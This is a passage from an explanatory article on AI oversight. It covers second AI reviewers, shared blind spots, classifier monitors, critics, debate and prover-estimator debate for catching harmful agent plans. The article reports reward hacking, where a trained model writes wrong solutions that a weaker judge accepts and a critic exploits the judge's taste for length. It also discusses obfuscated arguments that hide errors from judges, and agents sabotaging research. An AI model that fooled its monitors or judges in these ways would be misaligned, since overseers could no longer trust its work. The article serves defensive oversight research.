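More encouragingly, errors at the children's hospital were less likely and less serious when nurses did a double-check that the rules did not require. Nurses who chose to check may have been more careful, or may have asked for help with the doses they doubted. Because nobody assigned the checks at random, the study can't separate these explanations. Both suggest that a second reviewer called in because of a specific doubt may do more good than one who signs off on everything.

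### Models checking models

A second AI reviewer costs far less than a second nurse. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that people are experimenting again with the old idea of writing many versions of a program, because language models have made it cheap. Running one reviewer twice, or three reviewers from the same company, is just as easy. But if the reviewers find the same steps hard, a hundred verdicts may be little better than one.

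*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) argues that this is a problem for AI oversight generally. In one experiment, the version of Google's Gemma 2 27B trained to follow instructions judged about 8,700 responses from each of 37 models, including the base version of Gemma 2 27B, smaller models from the same family, and models from Meta, Microsoft and Alibaba. This range makes it possible to compare a judge's judgments of models like itself with its judgments of others.

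If two models are each right 95% of the time, they agree on at least 90% of cases, even if they never make a mistake on the same case. High agreement between two good reviewers therefore doesn't by itself show that they think alike. A better measure is whether they are wrong on the same cases more often than would be expected by chance, given their separate error rates.

Anthropic's work with Apollo Research allows a rough estimate of how much a second reviewer adds when both reviewers are versions of the same classifier. The old version missed about 12% of the attacks, and the updated one caught about half of the unseen attacks that the old one had missed. If both versions ran and either could block an action, around 6% of the attacks would get past them. Multiplying their miss rates, 12% and 7%, would give 0.8%, but that assumes the two versions' misses are independent.

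The estimate is rough because the 12% and 7% include attacks that Apollo had shared with Anthropic, while the figure of one half comes only from unseen attacks. It still suggests that keeping the old version as a second reviewer would gain only about one percentage point over the new version alone. Apollo also designed the attacks to find the classifier's weaknesses, so the overlap may be different for honest mistakes.

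For those, overlap between the reviewer and the planner may matter more. A planner usually leaves out steps it recognises as dangerous, so it is in effect the first reviewer of its own plan. The harmful steps that remain are mostly ones it did not recognise, and another copy of the same model is likely to find them hard to recognise too. In the example with easy and hard steps, a reviewer with a catch rate of 90% would catch only 32% of the steps left in by a planner with the same difficulties.

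The available results are consistent with shared blind spots but don't prove them. OpenAI's code reviewer found a smaller share of the known problems in AI-written code than in human-written code, and the same underlying model wrote and reviewed code in OpenAI's product. But problems in AI-written code may also be harder for any reviewer to find. In a cleaner experiment, two models would each write plans and then review both sets. If each model caught more of the other's mistakes than its own, by more than its general ability could explain, the cause would be shared blind spots.

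Using a model from another company is an obvious precaution against shared blind spots, but it may not remove them all. The students at Knight and Leveson's two universities worked separately, a continent apart, and still made the same mistakes because the problem made those mistakes easy to make. Similarly, two companies' models may have been trained on much of the same public text. If that text rarely mentions that a hosting provider keeps backups inside the volume they protect, both models are likely to lack that information.

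### Which differences help

The best evidence is for giving the second reviewer different information from the first. In Wu and colleagues' tests, giving the same reviewing model a record of a command's effects instead of the full conversation cut the share of dangerous tasks that ended in harm from 17.6% to 1.0%. Since the model was the same, the information must have made the difference. They did not publish how many tasks were missed under both arrangements, but the second arrangement missed so few that the number must be small. This suggests that a company with one good model could benefit more from showing two copies of it different information than from showing both the same information.

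A second reviewer with different knowledge should help when the danger takes expertise to see, as long as that knowledge concerns the danger. The code reviewer who did not know how weak MD5 was would not have been helped by a second look, but a colleague who knew could have pointed it out. Neither a second accountant nor a lawyer would help the first accountant with the administrator role, even though the lawyer's training differs more from the first accountant's. The students in Knight and Leveson's experiment also had varied training, but apparently not in the points of geometry and rounding that caused their shared faults.

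The case for using different methods rests mostly on theory. Littlewood and Miller show that, when the methods are equally good, a mixture is best for a system in which any one version can prevent the failure. With five versions and three methods, splitting the versions 2-2-1 among the methods is better than splitting them 3-1-1. They found no simple rule for systems that decide by majority. Littlewood and colleagues add that people seldom know in advance which method is strong on which cases. For plans, a reasonable guess is to pair a reviewer who reads the whole plan with one who checks each step against the actual state of the system, since they fail for different reasons. None of the studies described here measured how much such a pair would catch together.

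There is even less evidence about incentives. The hospital studies suggest that requiring a second check does not make it careful, and people may relax when someone else shares the responsibility. Hiding the first verdict would at least prevent the second reviewer from copying it. Paying reviewers for each danger they find might make them try harder, but could also lead them to reject more harmless steps. Payment would not help a reviewer who already tries hard but doesn't know what the step does.

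A developer can test a candidate second reviewer on harmful steps that the current reviewer approved, mixed with harmless ones. This directly measures the second factor in the multiplication, but it requires many harmful steps. Anthropic's classifier missed about nine of the 52 real overeager actions in its March test. If a second reviewer caught three of those nine, its catch rate on such misses could be anywhere from 12% to 65%. To collect 100 misses at the same rate, Anthropic would need nearly 600 harmful actions that someone had already recognised as harmful.

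## Can a critic or an opponent in debate show a reviewer the danger?

A second reviewer can tell the first what is wrong with a plan and leave the decision to them, rather than voting on it. This could help because people often recognise a danger that they would never have found themselves. For example, the accountant who approves the administrator role might reject it after reading that its holder can delete the whole account, and could check this in the cloud provider's documentation.

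A vague warning helps less than a specific one. Most of the code reviewers who missed the negative number of days still missed it after Braz and colleagues told them there was a security flaw somewhere. If someone had suggested entering minus five days, the reviewers would only have had to work out what the program would do.

A *critic* reads a plan and lists its flaws, and the planner doesn't reply. In *debate*, two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a *judge*, who may be a person or a weaker AI system, picks the winner. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. The winner earns the reward, so each side has a reason to expose the other's errors.

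Researchers often compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single system argues for one answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that everyday AI use has the same structure, because one person decides whether to accept one model's answer.

### From a whole plan to one fact

Suppose an agent plans 16 steps to repair a company's staging environment, and one AI system argues that none of the steps is harmful. Its opponent objects to step 9, which deletes a storage volume, because the volume holds live customer data. The defender replies that the company could restore the data from a backup. The opponent answers that the hosting provider keeps a volume's backups inside the volume, and the defender denies it. The judge now only has to determine where the provider keeps its backups, and can do that by reading one page of documentation.

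This debate is invented, but the same backup arrangement caused unexpected problems for PocketOS. An opponent who had read Railway's documentation could have pointed out the arrangement.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example from code review. The opponent claims that a function returns a wrong value, then blames one library call inside it, then claims that the live system runs a different version of the library from the one documented. The judge checks the version number without needing to understand the rest of the code.

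Debate can reduce a very large question to a small one. If the defender splits its claim in half each round and the opponent picks the half with the error, ten rounds narrow 1,024 small claims to one. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, compare this to a game of Go, which follows a single path through an enormous tree of possible moves but still gives evidence of who plays better.

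### What the experiments found

OpenAI built a critic in 2024 to find bugs in code written by AI models. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) cites research showing that such critics help people find flaws but sometimes invent problems. It also cites a 2022 finding by William Saunders and others that larger models were better critics but produced work that was harder to criticise. A critic that improves along with the planner may therefore get no better at finding flaws in the planner's work.

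Flaws that a critic invents, like other false alarms, matter most when real flaws are rare. A reviewer who always believed the critic would reject many harmless plans, but one who had learned to ignore it might also ignore a warning about a real danger.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarises early experiments on debate, which gave mixed results. Akbir Khan and others found in 2024 that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges answer questions about a text that only the debaters could read. Making the debaters more persuasive helped the judges further. In the same year, Zachary Kenton and others tested debate on tasks where the debaters had no such private information, including mathematics, coding and logic. On these tasks, judges did not consistently do better with debate than when asked for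 an answer without it.

The comparison suggests that some of the early gains came from debaters quoting evidence the judge couldn't see. Quoting evidence could still help a reviewer catch hidden harmful steps, because the reviewer often lacks a fact about the setting, such as where the backups are. It is less promising when the reviewer has all the facts but has failed to put them together, as with the burner and the napkins.

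Elasky and colleagues tested that harder situation. A model wrote a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, and a weaker model, which could see the whole problem and the solution, judged whether the solution was correct. In the debate version, a critic also read the solution and argued that it was right or wrong. Unlike in many earlier experiments, the critic did not have to argue for a side it did not believe.

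The score is macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well the judge identifies correct and incorrect solutions. For a sample of correct verdicts, the last column shows how often the judge worked through the problem on its own instead of summarising what the debaters said.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain over consultancy | Judge did its own check, consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 points | 99% → 98% |
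| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 points | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 points | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 points (could be chance) | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points (could be chance) | 67% → 53% |

In the three pairs that gained, the critic was better than the judge at telling right from wrong solutions, and the judge checked the critic's claims. These judges accepted wrong solutions 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points less often and rejected about as many right ones as before. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did less checking of its own once it had a critic to read, and agreed with the critic instead.

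Five pairs are too few to establish how much each condition matters. The first gain also shrank to 7.3 points when the judge had simpler instructions. Almost all the improvement came from a single criticism, and letting the two sides answer each other changed few verdicts. For a company reviewing plans, one independent critic may therefore work about as well as a full debate, and it costs less.

### Human judges

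Carro and colleagues tested debate in experiments with a total of 507 people. They chose ten scientific and technological topics that few people know well. Participants picked one of two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and picked again. Each debater had three turns of at most 100 words.

Debate raised the share of correct answers from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single consultant, the share fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference that could easily be chance. The starting scores are low partly because the researchers had about half the judges begin with a false belief about the topic. The improvement with debate is encouraging, but 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The published percentages fit a group of 92 judges, which would give the 57.6% result a 95% confidence interval of about 47% to 67%.

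When several people read the debate and the researchers weighted their votes, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussion was riskier, because in panels of similar judges, people in a minority with the right answer gave it up more often than people in a minority with the wrong answer corrected it. If the same happens in plan review, the only person who has seen the danger may be talked out of it.

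Results for AI judges were mixed. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9% with debate, although that drop could be due to chance.

People may judge better when a debate gives them something concrete to check. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), participants who cited physical evidence to explain their verdicts tended to be right more often, though the sample was small and the cases varied in difficulty. This finding fits the invented debate about the storage volume, where the judge ends up with a page of documentation rather than an impression of who argued better.

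### Training the critic to win

Results from untrained debaters may not hold once developers reward models for winning. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash to solve mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. When the judge read only the solutions, the model's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell, because the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. When the same model also played a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level for much longer. With training on the correct answers, accuracy reached 77.3%.

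Steady accuracy matters more than the two extra points, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and so doesn't know when to stop training.

However, the critic could also learn to fool the judge. In early runs it wrote longer and longer criticisms and won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues solved this by limiting criticisms to at most 150 words. They think a critic will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict it in some similar way. But the limit also prevents the critic from fully explaining real dangers that take more than 150 words to explain.

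A critic that always convinces the reviewer that a plan is dangerous is useless for plan review, because the reviewer would reject every plan. A critic should therefore lose reward for attacking a harmless plan, but this requires someone to know that the plan was harmless.

### When the opponent can't find the error

The opponent in the debate about the storage volume knew which step was harmful, but an opponent may not always know. In 2020, Beth Barnes and Christiano described *obfuscated arguments*, which contain an error that neither side can feasibly locate, even if both know it is there.

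Brown-Cohen and colleagues give an example with prime numbers. A computer can quickly establish that a very large number is not prime without finding its factors, which may be practically impossible to find. A dishonest debater claims that such a number is prime, divides the possible factors into ranges, and claims that no range contains an actual factor. The opponent can tell that at least one of these claims about the ranges is false, but it would have to find a factor to show which one.

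Suppose an argument rests on 100 claims, exactly one of which is false, and the judge has time to check five. An opponent who can locate the error points the judge to it and wins with one check. An opponent who knows only that an error exists can do no better than name five claims at random, which gives the judge a 5% chance of finding it. If the judge accepts any argument in which five checks find no error, the dishonest side then wins 95% of the time. If the opponent could narrow the error down to 20 claims, the judge's chance of finding it would rise to 25%.

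The judge also learns very little from the checks. A judge who initially saw a 50% chance that the argument contained one such error would still see a 48.7% chance after five claims turned out to be true. Rejecting the argument on the opponent's word wouldn't solve the problem, because a dishonest opponent could make the same accusation against a sound argument.

The same trouble can arise when a plan's danger comes from a combination of steps. An opponent that sees that the burner and the napkins are dangerous together can name that pair. But if it only suspects that one of the 190 pairs in a 20-step plan is dangerous, checking five pairs at random will find the dangerous one 2.6% of the time.

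Some dangers are spread over so many steps that pointing to any one false claim won't convince the judge. Suppose an agent proposes 100 changes to a server with 10 gigabytes of spare memory, and the defender says that each change uses 0.09 gigabytes, or 9 in total. Each actually uses 0.11, or 11 in total, so the server will run out of memory. If the judge can measure a single change only to within 0.05 gigabytes, all 100 claims will look acceptable. The opponent would do better to ask for a test of all the changes together on a copy of the server.

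### How much the judge has patience to hear

Even when both debaters know every fact about the world, the true answer may lose because the judge can't listen for long enough. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) studies this in a simple mathematical model where each debater may reveal *N* facts. The judge updates correctly on each fact but ignores the possibility that the debaters chose their facts strategically.

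If the right answer depends on *N* facts or fewer, the truth wins, because either debater can reveal all of them alone. If it depends on *N* + 1, the result can be as wrong as possible. Kovařík and Carey describe three kinds of question that cause trouble:

- One side needs many more facts than the other. To prove that every step of a plan is safe, the defender has to cover every step, while the opponent can simply avoid mentioning the safe ones.
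- Each new fact can reverse the answer. The judge then either stays undecided or keeps siding with whoever spoke last.
- A misleading point takes little time to make and a long time to answer. The opponent says that step 4 turns off a firewall, and the defender has to spend a turn explaining that step 5 turns it on again.

How badly this affects plan review depends on what the judge expects. Suppose a 20-step plan is safe, but the defender only has time to show that ten of the steps are. A judge who thinks each remaining step has a 50% chance of being harmful will put the chance that all ten are safe at one in 1,024. A judge who thinks each has a 1% chance of being harmful will put it at about 90%. So a sensible judge can accept a safe plan without a full proof, but will also accept a plan whose harmful step nobody mentions.

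Debate works better when each fact is a separate piece of evidence for or against the answer. Each debater then does best by choosing the strongest evidence for its own side, and the speaking order makes no difference. Kovařík and Carey also suggest testing any debate by swapping the speaking order. If the outcome changes significantly, the debate is probably not tracking the truth. A company could run this test on its own plans without knowing which are harmful.

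### Betting on the claims

Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed *prover-estimator debate* to stop obfuscated arguments from winning. The opponent no longer has to find the error. It only has to say how likely each claim is to be true:

1. The *prover* gives an answer, such as "this plan is safe". The *estimator* gives the probability that the plan is safe.
2. The prover breaks the answer into smaller claims.
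3. The estimator gives probabilities for these claims, including how likely they are to be true or false together.
4. The prover picks one claim and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
5. They break that claim down in the same way, and continue until a human can judge what remains.

In the last round, the prover's reward is

*s* × (*h* − *p*),

where *p* is the estimator's probability, *h* is 1 if the human finds the claim true and 0 if not, and *s* is 1 if the prover said "too low", −1 if it said "too high" and 0 if it said "about right". The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. Earlier rounds use a similar formula to check whether the estimator's probabilities agree from one level to the next. The prover also earns a small reward at the start if its answer agrees with one drawn at random using the estimator's opening probability.

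In the example with 100 claims, suppose the estimator knows that exactly one is false but has no idea which. It can consistently give each claim a 99% probability and the whole argument 0%, because one false claim makes the argument fail. The prover doesn't know where the error is either. If it picks a claim at random and says that 99% is too low, it gains 0.01 in 99 cases out of 100 and loses 0.99 in the other, which averages zero. The prover therefore no longer benefits from hiding the error where nobody can find it.

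A dishonest estimator, however, can give the same figures for a sound argument, in which all 100 claims are true. The prover can then show that any claim it picks is true, but this earns it only 0.01, so the rewards for a sound argument and an obfuscated one are nearly the same.

For this reason, the method works only for arguments that don't depend too much on any one claim. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument *ρ-stable* if its conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong whenever each claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong. A lower ρ is better. In their example, two thirds of published studies support a drug. The claim that most studies support it has a ρ of 4, because many studies would have to be wrong to reverse the majority.

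The claim that all 100 steps are safe has a ρ of 100, the highest possible for 100 claims. If each step has a 1% chance of being harmful, the chance that at least one is harmful could be as high as 100%.

### What the theorem guarantees

Let *d* be the number of times the debaters break a claim down. The theorem has two parts:

- If the prover can correctly answer every claim in its argument and the argument is ρ-stable, an honest prover earns at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1) on average, whatever the estimator does.
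- If a prover gives the right answer to a share *c* of questions, some estimator can hold its average reward to *c*/ρ^(*d*+1) + η. The margin η can be as small as the developers like, but a smaller margin takes more computing.

Honesty is therefore the best strategy if the margin is small enough, and the second part holds even when the prover's argument is unstable or obfuscated. The estimator needs more computing power than the prover, but not impractically more if the prover breaks each claim into only a few parts.

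The stability condition is a serious restriction for plans. With one level, an honest prover is guaranteed to earn at least 1/16 when ρ is 4, but only 1/10,000 when ρ is 100. The estimator's work also grows exponentially with the number of claims at each level, so it couldn't handle 100 at once. Repeatedly splitting the steps in half takes seven levels, with a ρ of 2 at each. Brown-Cohen and colleagues estimate that training with *d* levels needs on the order of ρ^*d* debates to get a useful signal. Here that is 2⁷, or 128, which is no better than having a human check all 100 steps.

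The method rejects unstable arguments, so instability can cause false alarms but not misses. A planner could avoid these false alarms with a safety argument that doesn't rely on every step. Suppose a plan has three safeguards: a backup stored elsewhere, a credential that can't delete live data, and a successful trial on a copy. If any two of them are enough to prevent serious harm, ρ is 1.5. If each safeguard has a 5% chance of failure, the chance that at least two fail is at most 7.5%, even if their failures are correlated. For a 20-step plan in which every step has to be safe, a 5% chance of harm per step allows no guarantee.

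The theorem also assumes that the human judges the final claim correctly, and it concerns average performance over many questions, not any single answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave experiments with language models to future work. The paper's first version, published in 2025, defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong. Three researchers who later joined as authors found and fixed the error, and the corrected version dates from July 2026.

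### A safety case that depends on debate

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. Buhl and colleagues sketched one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. The agent works in a data centre with no outside connection, and the company resets the data centre after each job. The argument has four main claims:

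1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game well.
2. An agent that plays the game well gives correct answers most of the time.
3. Continued training keeps its error rate low during use.
4. The few remaining errors can't add up to an unacceptable outcome.

The second claim needs a form of debate in which obfuscated arguments lose. Buhl and colleagues had in mind prover-estimator debate, which was not yet published, so their argument also assumes stability, which they are not yet sure how to support. They also have no reliable way to show that a model isn't holding back its best arguments during training, and they expect good human judgement to be among the hardest parts to secure. They conclude that nobody could make a strong argument of this kind with 2025 techniques.

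The fourth claim matters most for hidden harmful steps. An agent that takes 10,000 actions with an error rate of 0.1% will make about ten errors. The company is probably safe if sabotage takes 50 coordinated bad actions, but deleting a live database takes only one. Buhl and colleagues limit their argument to settings where no small number of errors can do great damage, so it doesn't cover an agent that can delete live data.

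They also acknowledge that debating individual questions might miss errors that are harmless separately but harmful together. Debating the agent's actions as it works reduces this risk somewhat, but they expect to need other methods too.

### Dangers that neither side knows about

A debate can bring out only what one of the debaters knows or suspects. The experiment by Elasky and colleagues shows this limit fairly directly. In the three pairs where the critic helped, the judge's score ended up within three points of the critic's own, so the judges gained little beyond what the critic knew. The critics erred mostly by agreeing with a wrong solution, and in those cases the judge heard no objection.

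The more often an opponent finds real dangers, the more its silence should reassure a reviewer. If 1% of plans are harmful and the opponent finds 90% of the dangers, a plan that it can't fault has about a 0.1% chance of being harmful. If it finds only 10%, the chance is still 0.9%. A reviewer who trusts the second opponent's silence as much as the first's will be far too confident that the plan is safe.

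Using the same model for both sides makes this worse, because both sides tend to miss the same dangers. Carro et al. and Kenton et al. both used the same model. That is reasonable when the planner is arguing for something it could recognise as false, but an honest mistake is more likely to go unchallenged.

An estimator has a small advantage here, because it can lower the probability it gives a claim without identifying what is wrong with it. If 5% of agents' past guesses about storage volumes were false, a well-trained estimator would give the next such guess a 95% probability of being true. A 5% chance of error is a good reason to look up what the volume contains before an irreversible deletion. But the estimator can learn this error rate only from cases where someone eventually discovered the truth.

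Giving the opponent new evidence would help more than giving it another turn to speak. An opponent who has seen a trial run on a copy, or a list of what is stored on the volume, can raise a danger that the planner never considered. But tests can miss dangers that no one thinks to look for. In the 1930s, a judge would not have thought to request an experiment that would have revealed what the new refrigerants did to the ozone layer.
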